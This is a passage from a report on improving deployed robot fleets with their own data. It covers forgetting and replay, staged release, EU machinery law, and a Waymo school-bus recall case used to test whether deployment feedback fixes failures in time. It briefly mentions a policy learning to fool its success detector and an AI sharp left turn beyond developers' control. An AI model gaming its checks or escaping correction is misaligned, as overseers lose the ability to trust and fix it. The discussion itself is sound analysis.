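Four robots reached 80% about 2.4 times as fast as one, but they used 65% more robot time. The paper calls this speedup approximately linear, although a linear speedup would be four times. The central computer also had less time to train, so the extra robots may have supplied data faster than the computer could use it. A company that needs results quickly may still find the extra robots worthwhile.

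In a separate test, adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of fleet training raised it from almost the same starting level to 80.0%.

*Learning While Deploying* followed in May 2026 and trained one policy on eight tasks, including making tea and packing shoes. Its 16 robots collected about 60 hours of data in four hours. On the long tasks, the average score was 0.79 after training on existing recordings and 0.91 after adding the new fleet data. This is the most direct measurement of what the new data added, but the score isn't a success rate because evaluators gave partial credit for each step. A robot that completed seven of eight tea-making steps perfectly but didn't serve the tea would score 0.875.

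In the study with 96 robots, success on phone packing was 86.7% after training with 16 robots and 98.3% after training with all 96. Unlike the other two systems, this study's system needed no human takeovers after its initial training, but people still labelled attempts and reset scenes. When the same team used human corrections instead, adding robots eventually stopped helping on two tasks and reduced success on a third. The researchers suspect this happened because operators couldn't watch so many robots closely.

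Neither this study nor *SOP* separates the effect of the number of robots from the effect of the amount of data. Each robot worked for the same time, so a larger fleet always collected more data. To find out whether variety between robots helps, developers would need to compare, for example, 96 robots working for one hour with eight robots working for 12 hours.

### Evidence from businesses

Many companies could collect this kind of data. Hoque and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox used remote staff to help warehouse robots or self-driving vehicles. But a company can use remote help to keep a robot working without ever updating its policy, so the number of robots, hours or interventions it reports isn't evidence that the policy is improving.

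The useful comparison is between policies trained with and without the fleet's data, tested under the same conditions.

| Project | Where the robots worked | Evidence that new data helped |
|---|---|---|
| Weave and Physical Intelligence | Laundromat | Interventions per load halved, according to the companies |
| Herzog and colleagues | Offices | No test without the office data |
| *SOP* | Stations reset by staff | Success rose from 57.1% to 80.0% in one test |
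| *Learning While Deploying* | Stations reset by staff | Score on long tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.91 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Stations reset by staff | Success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3% |

The clearest improvements come from three studies at sites where staff reset the scene, all of which AgiBot helped to run on its own robots. Weave's result is the closest to evidence from an ordinary business, but it is based on a count of interventions.

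Physical Intelligence tested a finished model on box assembly for a chocolate factory, and Sunday tested its own on folding in homes. Neither company tested whether data sent back from the factory or the homes would improve its model.

Companies could produce better evidence at little extra cost. They could train two policies identically, except that one is trained without the latest month of fleet data, and assign them at random to working robots. Staged release, covered in the next section, already requires companies to run two versions side by side.

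### When data from one place or robot helps another

The gains in *Learning from Fleet Experience* carried over to other robots of the same model, but training on corrections from a single robot could make the policy worse at the three hardest tasks on other robots. The policy may have learned behavior specific to one robot and one operator.

Moving robots to a new building may affect their performance less than changing the objects they handle. In the waste-sorting project, the robots did equally well in offices and classrooms when the scenes were similar, but had much more trouble with the rubbish people actually threw away. The data would probably help robots in another office with the same kinds of rubbish, even if its walls and lighting looked different, but it might help less in a canteen.

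Differences between robot bodies are harder to overcome. The command that moves one robot's hand forward may move another's sideways, and a robot with six joints can't carry out commands for seven. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) deals with the first problem by defining the hand's directions the same way for every robot. Xiaomi first trained its model on recordings from handheld grippers, then on about 10,000 hours of data to transfer those skills to robots. Its own robots supplied 85% of the examples in this second stage. Sharing skills between bodies can therefore take a lot of data from the robots that will use them. π0.7's success at folding shirts with unfamiliar arms suggests that a broadly trained model may need much less of this data for some tasks.

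Shared data can also make a policy worse. If one robot's worn gripper pulls to the left, a policy trained on its corrections may learn to aim too far to the right, which would make the other robots miss. Developers can repair the gripper or exclude its data. Data may also conflict because two shops want the same product on different shelves. Developers can state each shop's rules in the robot's instructions so that the policy doesn't learn a compromise between them.

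A company with ten shops can test whether sharing data between them helps before relying on it. It can train one policy on data from nine shops and another on the original data alone, then run both in the tenth shop. Repeating this with a different shop left out each time would show which shops benefit from the others' data and which need their own.

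## Testing and releasing an updated policy

An update that teaches a robot to pack a new phone charger can make it worse at folding towels. A policy uses the same parameters for all its skills, so training on the charger also changes how the robot responds to towels. If the new data contains no towels, nothing in the training penalises that change. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a policy loses much of what it had already learned.

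### How much robot policies forget

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five tasks in turn, using only demonstrations of the current task. In a second version, they mixed in some recordings of earlier tasks (replay). In a third, they trained on all five tasks together. The table shows the final scores from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

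| Task, in the order taught | One at a time | One at a time, with replay | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 20 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Hang up a cup | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Press a button | 20 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Fold a towel | 32 | 96 | 92 |
| Push a box | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | 31.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 |

Without replay, the policy averaged 99 points on the first four tasks when tested just after learning each one, but only 18 on the same tasks after learning the fifth. Results were similar on five two-armed tasks, where the final average was 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

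Most updates after deployment are less drastic because they add data about a job the robot already does. Any damage is likely to be smaller but harder to notice. A towel-folding score of 32 is obvious within a few attempts, but confirming a drop from 97% to 93% takes hundreds.

An update can also break old skills by changing how the robot's movements are scaled. Developers usually rescale recorded movements to a standard range before training. If they recalculate the scale for each new dataset, the same policy output can produce a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they kept the first task's scale throughout.

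### Replay, adapters and limits on change

Replay needs little old data. Zhu and colleagues had 500 demonstrations of each one-armed task but stored only 100 in total, shared equally among the earlier tasks. By the fifth task, the store held 25 demonstrations from each of the four earlier tasks. One training batch in five came from the store. Storing only about ten demonstrations in total prevented forgetting almost as well.

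The share of training batches drawn from old data mattered more. When 5% of batches came from the store, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average. At 50%, scores on earlier tasks improved, but the policy learned new tasks less well. The right share also depends on the tasks. When the team alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, 20% was no longer enough, because training on one-armed tasks taught the policy to stop using its other arm. Raising the share to 30% and replaying two-armed tasks twice as often as one-armed ones largely solved the problem.

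Training on all the data together did worse than replay in both sequences, with the same number of training steps. The researchers think the tasks interfered with each other. Longer training might have helped, but a developer can't assume that including all the old data preserves every old skill.

Another remedy is to freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. If a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a common kind of adapter changes the layer's output to

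Wx + BAx,

where A and B are much smaller matrices. For a W with 2,048 rows and columns, A and B together might have 65,536 parameters, compared with W's 4.2 million. Zhu and colleagues describe a published method that gives each new task its own adapter. Old tasks then run on exactly the parameters they had before, so the policy can't forget them. The price is that something has to choose the right adapter, and what the robot learns about one task doesn't improve the others. A single adapter that developers retrain for every update can still forget.

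Developers can also limit how far the parameters move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = loss on new data + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value before the update, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance for earlier tasks, and λ sets the penalty's strength. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared EWC with replay in simulation on two VLAs, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. On one set of ten tasks, π0's success at earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points with no remedy, 61 with EWC and not at all with replay. GR00T lost about 75 points with or without EWC, and the penalty also made it worse at learning new tasks. A different penalty strength might have worked better, but on this evidence replay is the remedy to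 try first. Its main drawback is that the developer has to keep old recordings, which privacy rules or customers may not allow.

The same study found that large pretrained models forget less than small policies trained from scratch, provided they get some replay. With 2% of the old data kept for replay, success at earlier tasks fell by 10 to 20 points for the pretrained models and by 40 to 50 for the small ones. Some of the apparent loss was shallow, since a few steps of further training restored the old skills.

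Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests like these underestimate forgetting because the tasks resemble each other, the benchmark may have been in the models' pretraining data, and earlier studies scaled movements using data from all the tasks, including ones the policy had not yet been trained on. These objections are fair, but the simulated and real-robot results agree on the main point. Without replay, the pretrained models in simulation also lost between 56 and 76 points, and with enough replay they lost very little, as on the real robots. A large model is therefore easier to protect from forgetting, but it still forgets a lot without replay.

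### From old failures to the whole fleet

Whichever remedy developers use, they have to check that it worked. A regression test checks that the robot can still do something it could do before the update. A cautious release starts with these tests, then moves through simulation, supervised trials on real robots and a small share of the fleet before the new version goes to every robot.

Developers can run the first regression tests without a robot by feeding the new policy the camera images from just before past failures and checking whether it now chooses a better action. The tests should also include past successes, because the new policy may have forgotten how to do tasks that nobody has complained about. These tests are quick, but they can't show what would happen after the new action. On a real robot, that action would change the next image, and small errors could compound. If the recordings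 were also in the training data, the policy may have memorised the answers, so developers should keep some failures out of training.

In simulation, each action the policy takes affects the situation it faces next, and developers can run thousands of attempts overnight. They can move a lamp, swap a mug or start the arm in an awkward pose. But a simulator contains only the problems that someone has built into it. It may also model friction or cloth inaccurately, so a policy can pass with a grip that would slip on a real shirt.

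Supervised trials on hardware reveal many of these errors. Evaluators should compare the two versions blind, in random order and on each important task separately. But these trials are too small to find rare faults, and the scenes evaluators set up tend to be tidier than those at customers' sites.

The next step is to give the new version to a few robots in ordinary use, chosen at random. If the company picks its easiest sites, the new version will look better than it is. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100 makes 50 attempts a day. If five of them run the new version for a week, those five will make 1,750 attempts, and a fault that occurs once in 2,000 attempts has about a 42% chance of not appearing.

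The company therefore has to keep monitoring as it extends the release, perhaps to 25 robots and then to all 100. It should decide beforehand what would stop the release, such as any contact with a person or a set number of extra failures on an important task, so that it isn't tempted to explain away bad results. But having too many sensitive alarms leads to frequent false ones. If the company monitors 20 tasks and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, 64% of weeks will contain at least one.

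Rollback means returning the robots to the previous version. Developers therefore have to store everything the old policy needs, including its scale for movements and the matching control software. They should switch versions between attempts, as *SOP* does, so that a robot doesn't change policy while holding a glass. Rollback can't repair damage already done. It also brings back the failures that the update fixed, and the old policy may not work well if a shop has rearranged its shelves since the update.

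### When the average improves but one task gets worse

Suppose a supermarket robot makes 1,000 attempts a day. Most are routine, such as putting tins on shelves, but 100 involve restocking a freezer and shutting its door. An update raises the average success rate from 94% to 97%.

| Task | Attempts a day | Old success rate | New success rate | Old failures a day | New failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
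| Routine restocking | 900 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 58.5 | 22.5 |
| Freezer | 100 | 98.5% | 92.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 94% | 97% | 60 | 30 |

The update halves the total number of failures but makes freezer failures five times as common. If a routine failure costs 1 unit and a freezer failure costs c units, the daily cost is 58.5 + 1.5c with the old policy and 22.5 + 7.5c with the new one. The new policy is cheaper only if c is less than 6. A misplaced tin takes a member of staff a minute to fix, while an open freezer can spoil hundreds of pounds' worth of food, so the company shouldn't release this update for every task.

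A test of 200 attempts with the usual mix of tasks could have missed the problem. Only 20 attempts would involve the freezer, and the new policy would complete all 20 without a failure about one time in five. In 200 freezer attempts each, the old policy would be expected to fail three times and the new one 15 times. If the two were equally good, the old policy would have three or fewer of the 18 failures less than one time in 200.

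The best choice is probably to use the new policy for routine restocking and keep the old one for the freezer. This would raise the average to 97.6%, higher than either policy alone. The company would first have to test the switch between them, because the old policy may have to start from arm positions that are new to it, as happened with Telrandhe and Sharma's robot. Meanwhile, the developers can retrain the new policy with more freezer recordings in the replay data.

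Before replacing the old freezer policy, the team should decide how large a drop in success they would accept. Showing that success has fallen by no more than one percentage point from 98.5% would take about 1,800 freezer attempts per version, with a 5% risk of approving a policy that is one point worse and a 20% risk of rejecting one that is just as good. If the two versions shared the fleet's 100 freezer attempts a day, the test would take 36 days. A cheaper option might be a door sensor that sounds an alarm when the freezer stays open.

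This kind of calculation suits failures that only cost money. If failures at the task that got worse could injure someone, fewer misplaced tins would not make up for it, and the company should hold the update back for that task even if the evidence of harm were weaker.

### Learning continuously or in fixed versions

All of these tests require the policy to stay the same until testing is finished. A robot that updates its own policy as it works can adapt to a new lamp or a worn gripper within hours. But if 100 robots each update once a day, they produce 700 policies a week. Testing each one 300 times would take 210,000 attempts, six times as many as the fleet makes in that week. An engineer investigating an accident would also have to find out which policy the robot was running at the time.

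Continuous learning also depends on automatic feedback, so a faulty success detector at one site can worsen the policy of the robot there. The problem may go unnoticed because the other robots keep working normally.

With fixed versions, the company collects data continuously but releases a tested policy every few weeks. Every robot then runs a known version, and rollback is simple. But known faults persist until the next release, and a new fault can reach the whole fleet at once, which is why staged release matters. A release may also fail to fix the fault it was meant for, as in the case of Waymo's cars and stopped school buses, discussed in the next section.

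Developers can combine the two approaches by keeping the large model fixed between releases while each robot trains a correction with a strict limit on its size, as in residual reinforcement learning. They can test the robot with the correction at its limits, though they can't try every sequence of corrections. This makes sense for a task such as aligning a plug, where mistakes do little harm and a sensor can confirm success. For most other tasks, fixed versions are the safer default.

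### European rules on machines that keep learning

The choice also has legal consequences. The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027.

The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Stopping an arm when a person reaches into its workspace is a safety function, but folding a shirt normally isn't. The strictest rules cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include self-evolving behaviour, so it is open to dispute whether these rules cover a learned safety function that the manufacturer freezes before sale. A third party must assess any function that does fall in this category, according to the European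 Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. If the function is built into a larger machine, the requirement covers only the system that performs the function.

Several other duties bear directly on updates:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution after sale.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
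- The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software.
- The log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years from each upload.

Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Both rules apply beyond safety functions, so they could cover a shirt-folding robot that keeps learning in a customer's home. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

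These duties don't rule out continuous learning, but most are much easier to meet with fixed versions of the policy. A manufacturer can also put the safety functions in a separate controller with fixed software, which limits the arm's speed and force and stops it near people. Developers can then update the folding policy without changing that controller. They still have to consider what the new policy might do within the limits, since even a slow arm can be dangerous if it is holding a knife.

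Under the regulation, a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a robot after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. The modification can be purely digital, but it counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. A manufacturer's planned policy updates would therefore usually not count, but a customer's retraining of a robot for a job the manufacturer never considered might.

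The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the regulation's January 2027 start date.

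*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) argues on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves a gap. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would explain why. The machinery regulation already requires self-evolving systems to keep some relevant records, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on, for example, training data. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in products to August 2028, so the gap is narrower than it sounds. The unions' stronger point is that nobody yet knows exactly what the replacement rules will require.

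### What the industrial robot standards cover

Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to show how they meet such laws. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine, and excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete application, including its integration, commissioning, operation and maintenance. The 2025 revision made the requirements for functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control functions that protect people, more explicit, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

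The published scopes of ISO 10218 Parts 1 and 2 don't mention retrained policies, so a developer who updates a policy should not assume that the robot's original compliance covers the new behaviour. The European edition of Part 1, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), has an annex that relates it to the EU's old Machinery Directive, not the new Machinery Regulation. Part 1 doesn't apply to robots in homes.

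## Does deployment feedback correct failures before they become dangerous?

A company will discover some faults in an update only once its robots are in use, however carefully it tests. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the faults do before the company fixes them. Some people who are relatively optimistic about AI risk expect robots, and AI systems in general, to do limited harm because developers can keep training a system on whatever goes wrong.

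### What the optimists claim

A developer whose robot fails under new lighting can collect data in that lighting and retrain the robot within days. The argument that deployment feedback corrects failures in time is partly a reply to pessimists, who expect AI systems to go wrong when conditions change after training, as human appetites did. Those appetites evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and they now make many people ill. Evolution could not correct them quickly when supermarkets arrived, because it works through slight genetic changes over many generations.

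The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow far beyond what its developers can control. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew much faster than evolution alone could have improved them. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Culture let humans pass their learning on, which produced a large gain in a short time. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because each update builds on the parameters from the last one.

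Pope's subject is how suddenly abilities might grow, so his post supports the hope about deployment only indirectly. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also calls part of the post misleading about evolution, and *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that fully explaining one episode wouldn't make evolution useless as evidence. This dispute matters less for robots, because developers clearly can retrain them and can run experiments to test whether the retraining works and how long it takes.

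In *Low Stakes Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests working first on settings where continued training would be enough because decisions are "low stakes", meaning that no small number of them matters much. The system then only has to behave well on average, over a period long enough for its developers to notice mistakes and retrain it. Christiano chose this case because it separates finding a good training objective from making a system pursue it reliably. He assumes low stakes and doesn't argue that real deployments have them. His relative optimism has other grounds. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that AI poses a large risk but that there are several "saving throws", or further chances of a good outcome if one thing goes wrong.

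In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, with businesses trusting it with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would then fail while little was at stake. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs.

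None of these authors makes the whole argument about deployment feedback, but their ideas combine into five premises:

1. Failures start small, so the first ones do little harm.
2. Someone notices them.
3. Developers can train them away.
4. The fix also works in situations that differ from the recorded failures.
5. The fix reaches the robots before a serious failure happens.

Feedback deals with a fault in time only if all five conditions hold for that fault. If each condition held independently for 90% of faults, all five would hold for only about 59%.

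### How the premises hold up on robots

Robot experiments support the third premise best. When developers know about a failure and can reproduce it, training often removes most of it, as it did when Amin and colleagues' robot kept folding shirts with the collar facing down. The halogen lamp in Julian and colleagues' tests was one exception. The training method also matters, since fleet data sometimes made a policy worse.

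There is less evidence that fixes generalise. Even after extra training, Lei and colleagues' pouring robot still often failed with a new container, and the waste-sorting robots handled a change of building better than unfamiliar rubbish. A developer who fixes a fault at one site therefore has some reason to expect the fix to work at similar sites, but much less to expect it to work on new objects.

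Some failures, such as a shirt on the floor, are obvious. Hidden damage is harder to notice, and so is a policy that has learned to fool its success detector. Automatic judges have improved a lot, but FIND tested its judge on only a few known tasks, and a judge can only check for the kinds of damage it has been asked about.

The experiments provide the least evidence for or against the first premise, because researchers mostly choose tasks in which failure does little harm. The harm from an error also depends on what the robot is holding. A robot that releases its grip half a second early might drop a sock in one home and a kitchen knife in another. The dropped sock is a useful warning only if someone realises that the same error could happen with a knife. If they only add more sock data, the robot may still drop the knife.

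The last premise is that the fix arrives in time. Even if robots can receive a new policy within seconds, the company first has to recognise the failure, find its cause and test the update. For rare failures, testing can take longer than all the earlier steps. Meanwhile, the robots either keep working with the fault or stop.

### Counting the failures before a fix

The cost of this delay depends on how many robots are working. Let λ be the number of failures per robot-hour, N the number of robots, h the hours each works per day, and D the number of days from the first failure to the fix. On average, the first failure comes after 1/(λNh) days, and the expected number of failures before the fix is

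1 + λNhD.

The 1 is the failure that reveals the problem. If a share s of failures is severe, the expected number of severe failures is

s(1 + λNhD).

Suppose a policy fails once in 100,000 robot-hours, a tenth of its failures are severe, and a fix takes 14 days.

| | 1,000 robots | 10 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-hours per day, at 20 hours each | 20,000 | 200 |
| Average wait for the first failure | 5 days | 500 days |
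| Further failures expected during the repair | 2.8 | 0.028 |
| Severe failures expected before the fix | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Chance of at least one severe failure | 32% | 10% |

On average, the larger fleet has about 0.4 severe failures before the fix, nearly four times as many as the smaller one. But it also does 100 times as much work and gets its fix after about 19 days rather than 514. If the fix is complete, then by day 514 the larger fleet will have averaged about 0.04 severe failures per million robot-hours, compared with about 1 for the smaller fleet. This supports the optimists' case, because a large fleet finds a rare fault quickly and all of its later work benefits from the repair.

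Faster repair prevents more severe failures, but only up to a point. If the 1,000 robots received the fix after one day, they would still be expected to have 0.12 severe failures, because the first failure has a one-in-ten chance of being severe however quickly anyone responds. Feedback can't prevent the failure from which developers learn of the fault, so to reduce that risk they have to find the fault before deployment or make its consequences milder.

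Releasing the policy to a few robots first wouldn't solve this either. Ten robots would have less than a 3% chance of showing the fault in 14 days. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 robot-hours for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take the ten robots more than four years.

The calculation assumes that someone recognises the first failure, which favours the optimists. If staff noticed only one failure in four, whether severe or not, the larger fleet would have four failures on average before anyone responded and 2.8 more during the repair, of which about 0.7 would be severe. The calculation also assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate, but robots in a fleet share a policy, so a change in a supplier's packaging could trigger the same fault in every shop in the same week.

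The most important assumption is that the fix works. If it removed only half the failures, the fleet of 1,000 robots would still have a failure about every ten days, and nearly four severe failures a year. That is far worse than a complete fix arriving two weeks late. Companies under pressure to respond quickly should therefore be careful about declaring a problem solved.

### What makes a deployment low-stakes

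In the same terms, Christiano's condition is that a deployment is low-stakes if its operators and the people around the robots can accept all the failures likely to happen before a fix, even if the first is among the worst. A robot that folds four shirts badly before a fix easily meets this condition, but one that helps frail people out of bed doesn't, because a single fall could kill someone.

The risk during a repair also grows with fleet size. If a repair takes 14 days and each robot makes 50 attempts a day, ten robots make 7,000 attempts in that time and 1,000 robots make 700,000. An outcome too rare to worry about with ten robots may be likely with 1,000. Expanding a fleet a hundredfold can therefore turn a low-stakes deployment into a high-stakes one, even if the task and policy stay the same.

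Developers can also reduce the harm a failure can cause. In the laboratory, force limits, barriers and motor cut-offs protected the equipment before the policies had learned anything. The experiments show that feedback can improve a robot within limits that engineers set in advance, but they provide much less evidence that feedback could replace those limits.

An operator can also stop the robots from doing the affected task until the fix is ready. This reduces h to zero for that task, so a slow repair costs money but causes no further failures. But someone has to be willing to stop a service that customers are paying for.

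### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

We can test the argument on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Its cars are robots in everyday use on public roads, and regulators have published much of the record of how it responded to a dangerous fault. The record doesn't show how much Waymo retrained learned models and how much it changed other software, so the case tests the whole cycle of feedback and repair rather than a particular training method.

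In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It hadn't caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle, so they moved off.

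An update had therefore created the fault by changing how an older feature behaved. Robot developers face the same risk whenever they retrain a policy. This complicates the optimist argument, because the process that delivers fixes can also deliver new failures to the whole fleet.

Waymo reached most of its fleet with the release in mid-September. It dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm went in. The company's monitoring found this event without a citation or complaint, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. The repair then went as follows:

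| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to decision to issue an urgent fix | 22 September to 30 October | 38 days |
| Decision to first installation | 30 October to 5 November | 6 days |
| Gradual installation across the fleet | 5 to 17 November | 12 days |

The whole process took 56 days, four times as long as in the invented example. Most of that time passed before the company decided to issue the fix. Waymo counted no collisions and 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

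NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report about an event dated 22 September, possibly the one already described. A car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the cars covered about two million miles a week, and judged that earlier similar incidents were likely. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the installation.

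### What happened after the fix

The Austin school district soon reported that the problem was continuing. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have been running the old software.

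Later violations are harder to explain this way. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. At least five violations must therefore have happened after the company updated every affected car, unless the district was slow to find some of the earlier ones.

The district recorded too few violations to show how much the fix helped. Allowing for holidays, there were perhaps five school weeks between the letter and mid-January. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations in that time, with about a one in four chance of five or fewer. Waymo, which had more data than the district, told the local station FOX 7 Austin that its performance had materially improved since the update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing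 school buses*). The district's count is consistent with a moderate improvement but rules out a complete fix.

One later violation had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then prompted the assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes these events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

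The November fix stopped cars from treating clearing the way as more important than waiting for the bus, but it couldn't have prevented a violation caused by a person's wrong answer. The two faults would count as the same kind of failure in a company's statistics, but they need different repairs. This is a practical difficulty for the fourth premise, because developers who train on a recorded failure fix the cause they have identified, and other causes of the same outcome remain.

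The January violation also shows that the people expected to catch a policy's mistakes can introduce their own. The car had stopped in the right place, but the human assistant's answer led it to commit a violation. Several methods for learning from interventions would treat that answer as a correction, and a robot policy trained on it would learn to be less careful around school buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to re-examine whether the fix had been adequate, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The fix may still have lowered the incident rate, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before then, and a lower rate over a longer period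 could still produce most of the incidents. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rates.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If that is right and the problem is gone, feedback did eventually correct it, but this took more than five months from the first known event, compared with 56 days for the original repair. Schools were on summer holiday for part of the period without citations, so the record for the new school year matters more.

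### Why nobody was hurt

Nobody has reported an injury in these school-bus incidents, and one could reasonably call that a success, since the failures were mild enough for the company to learn from them. But there are too few incidents to show that the fault was harmless. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by late January, according to Education Week (2026), which makes 33 with Austin's 24. By the rule of three, 33 violations without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as about one in 11.

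The true risk was probably much lower, because Waymo's cars had a second safeguard. The company told NHTSA that the systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while a car passed a bus. The fault made cars break an important traffic rule, but they could still brake for a child. Like the force limits on laboratory robots, this safeguard limited the harm from failures, which gave feedback time to correct them.

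That safeguard doesn't prevent every injury, even when the collision-avoidance system has no known fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. When NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation, it reported that the child had minor injuries. No evidence links the collision to the school-bus fault.

A car can be safer than a human driver overall and still have a particular fault that its developers are slow to fix. Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If so, taking the cars off the road altogether might have led to more injuries. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and in the January incident in Austin, five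 other vehicles passed the same bus.

The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating only from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until its cars could obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused. Waymo chose to rely on the repair instead. A pause during those hours would have prevented most of the later violations in Austin, whatever their cause, but Waymo would have lost the morning and evening rush.

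The conditions for noticing the fault were unusually good. Waymo could monitor its cars closely, and Austin's buses carried cameras that recorded any vehicle passing them illegally. The district, the police and two federal agencies all had reasons to investigate violations. Few household robots will be recorded by independent cameras or have a public body counting their mistakes. If a well-funded company under this much scrutiny needed months, a robot maker with less data and fewer outside observers shouldn't expect to do better with a similarly difficult fault.

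A second problem seems to have followed a similar course. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The two freeway faults may have had different causes, but the first fix evidently didn't enable the cars to handle closed roads in general.

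### Failures that can't be fixed by trying again

Waymo could keep improving its cars because after each failure the company, regulators and the public were still able to respond. Some critics of the optimist argument think the most dangerous AI failures would leave people unable to respond.

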